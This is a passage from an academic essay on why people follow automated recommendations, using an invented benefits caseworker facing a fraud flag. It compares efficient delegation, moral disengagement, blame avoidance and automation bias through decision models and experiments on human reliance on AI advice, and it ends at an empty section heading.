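A screen can also make harm more vivid. In *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, Bandura (2017) discusses military drone operators, who are far from the people they kill but watch them on video. Nearly half reported high stress. The US Air Force attributed this to workload. Bandura thinks the close-up images are a likelier cause, but he cites no test that separates the two. The caseworker's screen has no such images and reduces the claimant to a few bank entries and a 70 percent probability, much as a paper file might have done.

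In discussing dehumanisation, Bandura lists automation with bureaucracy and big cities among the features of modern life that lead people to treat one another impersonally. He gives no evidence that automation in particular has this effect. An office worker's indifference to a claimant known only by a number is also much milder than the wartime hatred in most of his examples.

### Obedience and engaged followership

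Much of the evidence for displacement comes from obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the early 1960s. Participants acted as teachers, and an experimenter told them to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the standard version, where the learner was out of sight, 65 percent of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In a version where the learner was in sight, 30 percent did.

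Milgram concluded that people who face an authority enter an "agentic state". *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, 2022) quotes the definition, in which a person in this state feels no responsibility for the act and sees himself as "an instrument carrying out the wishes of others". Milgram also thought that such people lose sight of the consequences. Birney considers the account unconvincing, partly because participants who kept giving shocks remained aware of the learner's distress.

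Haslam, Reicher and Birney argue in *Questioning authority* that Milgram's participants were "engaged followers", who continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the research. Their best evidence is how participants responded to the experimenter's prompts, which ran from "Please continue" to "You have no choice, you must continue". The more a prompt sounded like an order, the less participants complied, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had wanted to follow orders. In Milgram's own studies only the most reluctant participants heard the last prompt, which might explain why it failed, but Haslam and colleagues found the same pattern in a controlled experiment. Participants complied most when told that the experiment required them to continue.

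A caseworker who is proud of protecting public money might follow fraud flags in the same spirit. They have no need to displace responsibility for stopping a payment, because stopping it seems right to them. They would agree with a reminder that "this decision is yours", which might trouble a caseworker who has been using the computer to avoid responsibility.

People can take pride in their work and still avoid thinking about the harm it does. *Moral disengagement revisited* (Bandura, 2017) describes soldiers who believe in their mission but still need to disengage morally to bear the killing it involves. A caseworker could likewise believe in catching fraud but avoid thinking about the honest people the software wrongly flags.

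Interviews with Milgram's participants suggest another possible motive. In those analysed by Hollander and Turowetz, participants explained that they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Relatively few mentioned any commitment to him or to science. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, reply that these answers are compatible with engaged followership. The answers may also be excuses made afterwards. But if the participants meant them, they continued because they thought the experimenter knew better than they did whether the shocks were dangerous. That is closer to trusting an expert than to disowning responsibility for a wrong, so even the most famous evidence for displacement could be explained by participants' belief that the experimenter knew more.

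### The computer as a moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people use automation, applied these ideas to software that recommends decisions. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she calls an interface a "moral buffer" when it lets people distance themselves from what they are doing. The buffer is something outside the person, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes it easier for them to disengage morally.

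Cummings's main example is APACHE, a program that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation, but Cummings suggests that staff could come to feel that the computer, rather than they, had decided to switch off life support. She adds that the program has been consistently accurate and that staff are already overworked, both of which are good reasons to rely on it that have nothing to do with guilt. She presents the shift of moral burden as a danger and doesn't report any doctor or nurse who experienced it.

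Cummings suggests that a computer could make people feel less responsible in two ways. They might see it as a legitimate authority and displace responsibility onto it, or see it as another member of the group and diffuse responsibility across the group. She cites an interview study of 29 male computer science students, which found that they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. But blaming a computer for its own error is different from feeling less responsible for having followed it. Cummings also says that the loss of moral responsibility among people who work together through computers needs much more research.

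### Agency laundering

An organisation can use software to avoid answering for a decision, whatever its staff feel. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) explain this in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* with an example that involves no computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but does not want to face the colleagues who teach it. The head appoints a committee of people known to want the subject gone, and tells the angry colleagues that the committee decided.

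On their definition, someone launders their agency if they

1. are morally responsible for some matter,
2. give another person, process or machine a part in causing what happens,
3. present it as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability,
4. thereby obscure how much they caused themselves, and
5. therefore fail to account properly for events that they are responsible for.

The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. A head who fully expects a committee to abolish the subject, but appoints it out of a real commitment to shared decisions, is not laundering. This head has to explain only the decision to appoint the committee.

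Rubel and colleagues argue that Houston's school district laundered its agency when it dismissed teachers partly on the basis of EVAAS, software that scores teachers from their students' test results. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of student progress. But a class can progress for many reasons besides its teacher, so teachers dismissed as ineffective probably did not receive the true explanation.

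Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it. It also prohibited judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the court kept responsibility with the judge, but they admit that he may have found reasons to fit a score he had already seen. Any rule that requires written reasons has this weakness, because it cannot ensure that the reasons given are the real ones.

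Agency laundering better explains why an office might want fraud software than why a caseworker follows it. An office that advertises its software as neutral does give its caseworkers a ready excuse. But a caseworker who tells a claimant that "the system flagged it" may privately feel guilty, so evasive explanations to outsiders are poor evidence that the people giving them feel less responsible.

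### When the blame lands on the operator

Operators often get more blame than they deserve. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the person nearest to it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room's instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much. They shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Newspapers blamed human error, although the designers had left out important gauges and the managers had tolerated a troublesome pipe for weeks. She finds the same pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot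 disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. News reports concentrated on the pilots, though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

If people often blame the operator anyway, then a person who follows a machine to escape punishment may be making a mistake. This is less of a problem for Bandura's theory, which concerns self-blame, because an operator can feel innocent and still lose their job. Elish's cases count more heavily against the simpler idea that people follow machines so that others will blame the machine. That idea could still be right if people wrongly expect following the machine to protect them, since most operators never have an accident that would teach them otherwise.

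It is also unclear whether crumple zones make people defer more or less. The operators at Three Mile Island took the blame for overriding an automatic system, and one journalist said that without them "the plant would have saved itself". But when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the public focused on the safety driver, who had failed to intervene, even though Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and the car's original automatic braking was switched off. An operator would learn from Three Mile Island to leave the machine alone, but from the Uber crash to intervene.

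People sometimes blame the machine instead of its operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents, and the press attributed them to the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiries. Elish expects crumple zones, in which operators take the blame, mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. An error that stops a rent payment is similarly obscure and slow to emerge, but the caseworker, unlike the technicians, could have checked. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how often operators take the blame in ordinary offices.

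### Tragic choices

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) defends escaping responsibility for choices in which two moral obligations conflict and neither cancels the other, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. Danaher borrows a comparison between beliefs and wishes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. You stop believing that your wedding was on a Friday once the calendar shows a Saturday, but if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, you can choose Aruba and still wish to be in New York. Moral obligations persist in the same way as wishes, so even a doctor who chose as well as anyone could may go on feeling guilty about the other patient.

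Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that there was no conflict, which spares them distress but requires them to ignore the truth. They can make the choice and accept responsibility for it, which develops moral character but exposes them to harsh and often unfair blame. Or they can hand the choice to someone else, who then bears the distress. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so handing it the choice removes a burden that another person would otherwise carry. The benefit depends on nobody later blaming the person who delegated the choice.

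The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not reduce responsibility for it. Hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget between treatments are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the result is painful, and that nobody deserves much blame for a tragic choice. The second part of his reply works only for choices that really are tragic, and people who want to avoid blame have a motive to describe ordinary choices that way. Danaher acknowledges this danger and wants open discussion before anyone delegates. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral judgments.

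Programming a machine to make a trade-off can force its designers to state it exactly, which makes the tragedy harder to ignore. Danaher answers that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable because it spares people this knowledge. This is his most questionable suggestion, because the same opacity would prevent a patient from finding out why the hospital had cut their treatment, which is what Rubel and colleagues object to.

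Little of this excuses the caseworker with the doubtful flag. Whether the deposits are a loan repayment is a factual question, and a phone call might settle it. Choosing which claimant gets the only spare half hour of the day is closer to a tragic choice. Danaher's argument is also about delegation, and a caseworker who must still click "confirm" keeps at least part of the burden.

### When the theory applies

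Moral disengagement explains an act of deference only if the person holds a moral standard, sees that following the recommendation would violate it, and blames themselves less because of the machine. It does not explain deference by a caseworker who does not care what happens to claimants, because that caseworker has no standard to disengage from.

It can be hard to establish that someone has breached their own moral standards. In *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, Dahl and Waltzer (2018) point out that people who believe in keeping promises sometimes judge that they should break one. Similarly, a caseworker may believe that honest claimants should be paid, but think that an automated flag is strong enough evidence to outweigh a doubt about this one. That caseworker has weighed the case, perhaps badly, and has nothing to excuse. Moral disengagement requires a breach that the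 person would recognise in the case at hand.

The drop in self-blame must also come before or during the act. An excuse the caseworker thinks of that evening may ease their guilt, but it cannot explain why they clicked. If their guilt never fell, some other motive, such as blame avoidance, must explain the click.

The theory does not cover routine errors. Cummings describes an experiment in which participants tracked a target while monitoring gauges with automated help. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect recommendations even though they could have checked them. Nobody stood to be harmed, so they had no guilt to escape, and their behavior must have another explanation. A caseworker who honestly misreads a bank statement and accepts a wrong flag has also made a routine error. But a caseworker who believes that nobody should lose their rent money without a proper check violates that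 standard by confirming a flag unchecked, even if the flag turns out to be right.

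## What each explanation predicts, and where the predictions coincide

Efficient delegation and moral disengagement leave out at least two reasons for following a machine. People may fear what others will say if they overrule it, or they may not be paying attention.

Blame avoidance, which comes from fear of what others will say, overlaps with both explanations. A caseworker who confirms a doubtful flag to avoid a supervisor's criticism has worked out what is in their own interest, as an efficient delegator does. But their reasoning is about responsibility, as in moral disengagement, and has little to do with whether the flag is right or how long a check would take. Unlike moral disengagement, blame avoidance does not require the caseworker to feel less guilty.

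*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment programs such as COMPAS were reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. Judges who doubt a program are not deferring to its accuracy, though it may still save them time. Doctors can face similar pressure from NarxCare, software that advises on prescriptions. If they depart from its recommendations, they risk becoming known as "overprescribers" and possibly losing their licences.

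### Automation bias as an explanation

"Automation bias" often means any excessive reliance on a machine, but some psychologists use it only for errors with a particular cause. *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines it as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means that people look at the machine's output instead of the evidence. A caseworker who watches only for the software's red flags might confirm a wrong one, or miss a fraud that the software failed to flag. The second error is not deference, because the software recommended nothing.

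*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) links a related problem, complacency, to multitasking, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People can become complacent this way without having calculated that checking is a waste of time, or having anything to feel guilty about.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a flight simulation much like the gauge-monitoring experiment that Cummings cites. The experimenters told about 40 students that the automated monitor could be wrong but that the gauges were always right. The students still followed an average of 3.92 of the monitor's 6 wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent.

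Skitka also gave 70 students a hypothetical problem in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about which of an aircraft's engines had failed, and told them how reliable each source was. Most students chose the more reliable source, and overall they showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the simulations followed wrong instructions because they failed to look at the other evidence, rather than because they saw it and discounted it. This is plausible, although a student answering at leisure may weigh evidence more evenly than a busy pilot.

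Jovchevski and colleagues use the term "weak automation bias" for a person's failure to look at the evidence. In strong automation bias, a person sees evidence against the machine's decision but follows the machine anyway, out of excessive trust. The invented caseworker noticed that the deposits looked like a loan repayment, so weak automation bias cannot explain their click, though it could explain that of a colleague who never looked at the deposits.

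One objection to strong automation bias is that it may only be ordinary deference by people who are unsure of themselves. In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 pathologists gave up their own estimates for an AI system's in 67 of 560 cases. This made 38 estimates worse and 29 better, a reasonable record for someone in doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's reliability warrants, however confident the person feels. That definition is reasonable, but it does not identify a separate motive. Someone who defers to a machine because they sincerely overrate it is delegating efficiently on the basis of a false belief, so only inattention makes predictions that differ from those of efficient delegation.

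Inattention is easy to mistake for efficient delegation because both save effort. An efficient delegator has a reason for not checking and would start checking if that reason went away. Someone who habitually doesn't check may carry on after the software gets worse or the stakes rise. The two can overlap, since people can have good reasons for forming such a habit. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors that result from an unreasonable workload as automation bias, because evidence that nobody has time to consult is not really available. On that view, four minutes per file may be too little time for errors to count as automation bias.

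The diagnosis has legal consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias that the European Union's AI Act names. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this duty to be hard to enforce, partly because it is often difficult to establish what the correct, unbiased decision would have been. They also object that the duty falls on the provider, although the way the user's organisation works can also cause automation bias. If the cause is something other than automation bias, awareness may not solve the problem. It might help a caseworker who has stopped checking, but it would do little for one who already doubts the flag and is afraid of the supervisor.

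### When overriding makes a mistake more costly

McLaughlin and Spiess give the most precise account of how a recommendation can change behaviour without changing beliefs. In their model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky action. In a benefits office, the safe action is to suspend a payment and the risky one is to keep paying. Suspending the payment is safe only for the office, because the claimant loses the rent money.

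Let s be the cost to the caseworker of suspending an honest claimant, f the cost of paying a fraudulent one, and p the caseworker's estimate of the probability of fraud. Suspending has an expected cost of (1 − p) × s, and paying has an expected cost of p × f. The caseworker should therefore

keep paying if p ≤ s/(s + f)

A flag can affect this decision in two ways. It is evidence of fraud, so it may raise p. It may also add an extra loss, Δ, if the caseworker keeps paying against the recommendation and the claim turns out to be fraudulent. The rule then becomes

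keep paying if p ≤ s/(s + f + Δ)

Suppose that s and f are both 1, and that the flag raises the caseworker's estimate of fraud from 20 to 40 percent. Without the extra loss, the threshold is one half, so the caseworker keeps paying. If Δ is also 1, the threshold drops to one third and the caseworker suspends the payment, even though they still think the claimant is probably honest. The caseworker made good use of the software when they raised their estimate, but because the threshold also dropped, some of what they knew went unused.

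McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra loss makes people follow the recommendation at least as often, and never improves the decisions from the system designer's point of view. In some settings people would decide better with no recommendation. The extra loss has the most influence in difficult cases, where an error is likely whatever the person does, and no influence when the person is certain of the answer, because then they cannot make an error.

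The extra loss, Δ, can come from outside the person or from within. A doctor who departs from a recommended procedure may fear a malpractice suit, and a manager who hires someone against a program's advice will find it hard to explain if the hire fails. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra loss from loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one enjoys equal gains. If people treat the result of following the recommendation as their reference point, a worse result feels like a loss. A caseworker who weighs such losses twice as heavily as gains has a Δ equal to f, which is 1 in the example. This caseworker would make the same choices as a colleague who expects a reprimand worth 1, but would keep making them even if no supervisor could find out.

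In a variant of the model, any departure from the recommendation carries a penalty, even if the departure is correct. If this penalty is larger than s, the caseworker will suspend a claimant they know to be honest. The variant fits an office that requires a written reason for every override. A caseworker who avoids writing one only to save time is delegating efficiently.

### Adding blame to the acceptance rule

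The model does not reduce the penalty for mistakes made while following the machine, although McLaughlin and Spiess remark that a doctor may feel more justified in taking a risk when the algorithm agrees. Modeling moral disengagement requires such a reduction, which is convenient to add to Holstein and colleagues' rule for when a person accepts the machine's answer rather than working alone. The extension below is an illustration that neither paper proposes.

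In the original rule, every error costs β. Suppose instead that an error made while following the machine costs β − ρ, because the person can partly blame the machine, and that an error made while overriding it costs β + δ, because the person ignored its advice. The expected payoffs are then

following: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × (β − ρ)

overriding: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × (β + δ) − λ

As before, P_AI and P_H are the chances that the machine and the person are right, γ is the reward for being right, and λ is the effort of working alone. In this example, a caseworker is right 85 percent of the time, a machine is right 70 percent of the time, and γ and β both equal 1.

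| Effort λ | Relief ρ | Extra blame δ | Following | Overriding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | override |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 | override |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | override |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.55 | follow |
| 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.31 | follow |

With these numbers, neither the relief nor the extra blame is enough alone, but together they make following the better choice. An effort of 0.39 has the same effect without any blame, and following wins by the same margin of 0.09. The reason is clearer after rearranging the rule:

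follow if λ + (1 − P_AI) × ρ + (1 − P_H) × δ ≥ (P_H − P_AI) × (γ + β)

The right side is what the person gives up by following a less accurate machine. The left side adds effort and blame together, so we can't tell from one decision how much each contributed.

For an efficient delegator, ρ and δ are zero. In moral disengagement, ρ is the guilt that people spare themselves. In blame avoidance, both depend on how other people will react. The formula does not cover automation bias, because an inattentive person never compares the two payoffs. It is also only a rough version of Bandura's theory, which does not require people to calculate. The formula includes guilt about errors but not guilt about skipping a check.

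### Tests of the four explanations

The table gives the change in deference that each explanation predicts, other things being equal. For automation bias, it covers only inattention.

| Test | Efficient delegation | Moral disengagement | Blame avoidance | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine becomes less accurate, and people know it | less deference | less, but a weaker response | less, but a weaker response if following still protects them | little change |
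| Checking becomes cheaper | less deference | little change | little change, unless skipping an easy check attracts blame | less, if the evidence is now hard to miss |
| The stakes rise | less deference | could rise or fall | could rise or fall | little change, unless people become more alert |
| The harm falls on others instead of the decider | more, if the decider cares less about their loss | more deference | more, if others will object | no change |
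| People can no longer blame the machine, though it is equally accurate | no change | less deference | less deference | no change |
| Nobody else can see the choice | no change | no change | less deference | no change |
| Deferring costs extra and brings no gain in accuracy or effort | nobody pays | some people pay | some people pay, if others will see | nobody pays knowingly |
| Someone offers unwelcome information free | people take it if it could change their decision | some refuse it | some refuse it, if others could learn that they knew | people take it if they notice it |
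| Researchers measure guilt after the same harm | no difference predicted | less guilt after following | no difference predicted | no difference predicted |

The cleanest test is to change whether people can blame the machine while keeping its accuracy and the effort of checking it the same. An office could tell some caseworkers that the contractor is responsible for wrong flags, and others that whoever confirms a flag is responsible for it. Under efficient delegation, this should not affect how often caseworkers follow the software. The office would have to tell them how accurate the software is, because they might otherwise infer that it must be good if the contractor accepts liability.

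If deference does fall when people can't blame the machine, the cause could be either moral disengagement or blame avoidance. Making the choice private helps to separate them, since people can still reproach themselves for what nobody else knows. But true privacy is hard to achieve, because participants know that someone will analyse the data and may not believe a promise of anonymity. Privacy also doesn't remove loss aversion, so deference that persists in private is not necessarily a sign of guilt.

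Charging people to defer is also a good test if they know that the machine is no better than they are and they have nothing else to gain from deferring, including being spared the effort of deciding. Researchers can control for this effort by having everyone record their own answer before choosing whether to hand the decision over. Anyone who then pays is buying something other than accuracy or saved effort.

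Higher stakes are a poor test because they increase both the value of accuracy and the burden of responsibility. In the example where the payoff is 0.64 for following and 0.55 for overriding, suppose that γ and β double but the relief and the extra blame stay the same. Overriding then has the higher payoff, 1.25 to 1.04. If the relief and the extra blame also double, every payoff doubles and following remains better, 1.28 to 1.10. If they grow faster than the stakes, following becomes more attractive. Almost any result is therefore compatible with some version of blame avoidance or moral disengagement. The prediction for efficient delegation is definite only for people who are more accurate than the machine. Others should follow it however high the stakes are.

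Greater deference when other people bear the harm is just as ambiguous. The hypothetical caseworker loses nothing when a claimant cannot pay the rent. A caseworker who cares only about themselves therefore has little reason to check a flag for errors, while one who cares about the claimant might confirm the same flag to escape guilt over a wrong suspension. It is more informative to compare, among cases that harm others, deference to a machine that people can blame with deference to one that they cannot.

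A change in accuracy is a weaker test between the explanations than it appears, because most people who fear blame would also rather be right than wrong and so should also defer less to a worse machine. In the extended rule, the relief weakens this response but does not remove it. Each additional error by the machine reduces the payoff from following it by γ + β without the relief and by γ + β − ρ with it (2 and 1.2 in the example). A strong response to accuracy therefore shows that people care about accuracy but does not rule out other motives.

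Making checks easier can also be a misleading test. If the office puts the suspicious deposits in large type beside the flag, an efficient delegator will read them because it now takes only a second. An inattentive caseworker will read them because they are hard to miss, and one who fears blame may read them because ignoring them would look bad. Withholding the machine's risk score when it is least certain, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggest, has a similar problem. For someone who uses information well and has no other motive, losing the score cannot improve decisions, so an improvement would suggest fear of blame or loss aversion. But someone who used to accept scores to save effort might decide better simply because they now have to think.

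We can only conclude that people refuse free information to avoid knowing about the harm they do if the information could have changed their decision and would have taken almost no effort to absorb. A caseworker who deletes a long email about evicted tenants may just be busy. Saving time is a much less convincing explanation if the caseworker declines to see a one-line note on whether the claimant was honest.

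Lower guilt after following a machine is weak evidence for moral disengagement, because someone who relied on a usually accurate machine has less to feel guilty about, and the relief may come only after the decision. Unchanged guilt counts more strongly against moral disengagement than lower guilt counts for it. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but making pilots accountable had no significant effect. It is therefore also unclear whether feeling accountable makes pilots careful or careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

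### Motivated belief

The hardest case is a person who wants to confirm a flag and persuades themselves that the machine is right. This is a motivated belief, one that people hold partly because it seems to justify a choice they want to make.

The caseworker from the extended rule is right 85 percent of the time and uses a machine that is right 70 percent of the time. Without effort, relief or extra blame, the payoff is 0.70 from overriding and 0.40 from following, so the caseworker should override. If they come to believe that the machine is right 90 percent of the time, the apparent payoff from following rises to 0.80, and following looks better. They could instead judge the machine accurately but decide that they themselves would be right only 65 percent of the time. The apparent payoff from overriding then falls to 0.30, below the 0.40 from following, and "who am I to judge?" sounds like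 modesty. In both cases, the rule for efficient delegation fits the caseworker's choice perfectly without a term for blame.

Asking the caseworker why they followed the system will not show which explanation is right, because under either one they could honestly answer that they thought it was more accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an invented loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that its data contain too few people with such incomes, but follows it anyway and records the reason as good experience with the system. Jovchevski and colleagues use the case to show that deference can be biased even in a person who lacks confidence. The officer would record the same reason whether they sincerely trusted the system too much or had remembered its successes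 because refusing the loan was easier to defend.

After the task in Skitka's flying study, the students rated how far the monitor had improved their accuracy and how far it had let them "off-load responsibility". Students who gave higher ratings on either measure tended to follow more of its wrong instructions, with correlations of 0.59 for accuracy and 0.66 for responsibility. These figures fit both efficient delegation and moral disengagement, but they may not support either, because the students may have been justifying what they had already done. Also, "responsibility" in a simulation probably meant only the job of watching the gauges.

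Researchers who adjust their results for people's beliefs about the machine's accuracy can make the two explanations harder to tell apart. If guilt leads people to overrate the machine and therefore defer to it, holding the belief constant removes this effect of guilt from the results. Efficient delegation will then appear to explain behaviour that began with a wish to avoid responsibility.

A better test is whether the belief changes when people need an excuse. Researchers could show the same record of the machine's performance to caseworkers who must decide on suspensions and to observers who decide nothing. If the caseworkers rate the machine more highly, the information cannot be the reason. Researchers could also ask for ratings before people learn that they must decide, or pay them for accurate ratings. None of these methods is complete. A payment may be too small to outweigh the comfort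 of the belief, and someone who accepts that the machine is right 70 percent of the time can still decide that it is right about the claim at hand.

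## Experiments that vary accuracy, effort and reward

In an experiment, a participant who picks the wrong exit from a maze harms nobody. If the participant picked it because a machine suggested it, moral disengagement cannot be the reason, because that theory applies only when people breach their own moral standards. Experiments with harmless tasks therefore show how often people follow wrong advice when they have no guilt to escape. Researchers can also vary accuracy, effort and reward in these experiments to test whether deference changes as efficient delegation predicts.

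### Making errors easier to see

In several earlier experiments, people accepted an AI system's wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that this was because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes that had four exits, only one of which led back to the start. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

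In an experiment with 340 participants, people who saw only a suggestion accepted wrong ones more often in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either size, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in mazes of 50 by 50, which take the most effort to solve unaided. Other participants, who got the route in words ("left, up, right"), accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw it highlighted, and about as many as those who got no explanation. Efficient delegation predicts this, since tracing a written route through a large maze saves hardly any effort.

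In a small exploratory experiment, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, so people might not follow a machine when they can see it is wrong, at least if they have no other reason to follow it. But a blue line also draws an inattentive person's attention, so these results do not rule out inattention.

Changing the pay is a better test because it leaves the screen unchanged. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 114 people solve the largest mazes, with a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, but the effect was smaller than that of highlighting the route (0.93 versus 2.47 on the scale of the statistical model).

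In the experiments without bonuses, participants received $4 whatever they answered, so they had no financial reason to check the mazes. Those who caught errors presumably wanted to be right for its own sake, and a caseworker on a fixed salary might too.

### Paying people to work alone

Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus they had derived from their acceptance rule. They gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph first appeared with an AI system's answer and its confidence. Participants could accept the answer or choose a category themselves on another screen, where the answer was no longer shown. The AI system tended to do better than people on ten of the photographs, worse on another ten, and about equally well on the rest.

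Each participant worked under one of three payment schemes. The standard scheme paid 6 pence for every correct answer. The fixed bonus scheme paid 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 if the participant had chosen to work alone. The targeted scheme also paid 3 pence for a correct answer and added 6 pence for working alone, but only when the AI system's confidence was below 50 percent.

| | Standard | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
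|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI answer where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted the AI answer where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
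| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The top row comes closest to measuring overreliance. Even under the standard scheme, participants were selective, accepting 73 percent of the AI system's answers where it was better and only 22 percent where they were better, probably because they could see the system's confidence. Both bonuses reduced overreliance, but they also discouraged people from accepting good advice.

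Holstein and colleagues report that acceptance across all photographs fell from 50.5 percent under the standard scheme to 13.0 percent with the fixed bonus and 19.9 percent with the targeted bonus. These averages probably exaggerate the fall because they give extra weight to participants who nearly always made the same choice. That weighting would explain why 13.0 percent is lower than the rate for any of the three groups of photographs.

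Some participants also only pretended to work independently. Under the fixed bonus, participants often chose to work alone and then entered the same answer as the AI system. A matching answer doesn't prove copying, since an honest participant will often agree with the system, but one person admitted to taking the longer route "in order to receive the bonus" even when the AI system was right. Such people responded to the reward without thinking any harder about the photographs. A benefits office that paid caseworkers for "independent" decisions might likewise find that they chose the independent option more often without examining cases more carefully.

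The targeted bonus worked better, raising accuracy by more than seven percentage points on the photographs that people classify better. But it also slowed participants down and increased the mental effort they reported. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 under the standard scheme and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. An employer with a long queue of cases might reasonably prefer a scheme that yields more correct answers, even if it produces more overreliance.

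### An assistant that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant tried seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to a chatbot running GPT-4o could consult it whenever they liked. Hidden instructions from the researchers made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

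The table shows the percentage of puzzles that participants solved in the first and third experiments. The two right-hand columns include puzzles on which participants had access to the assistant but did not consult it.

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
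| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. They could somewhat distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not nearly well enough to avoid being worse off when the assistant was wrong.

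The second experiment had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Hurried participants consulted the assistant slightly less than people with unlimited time, on 49.9 percent of puzzles instead of 53.9, and adopted its wrong answers about as often. These results are some evidence against efficient delegation, which might predict that hurried people would consult the assistant more. The evidence is limited because typing a question also takes time, so the limit made it harder to ask the assistant as well as to think.

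In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent among the others. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still adopted more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

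### What the participants believed

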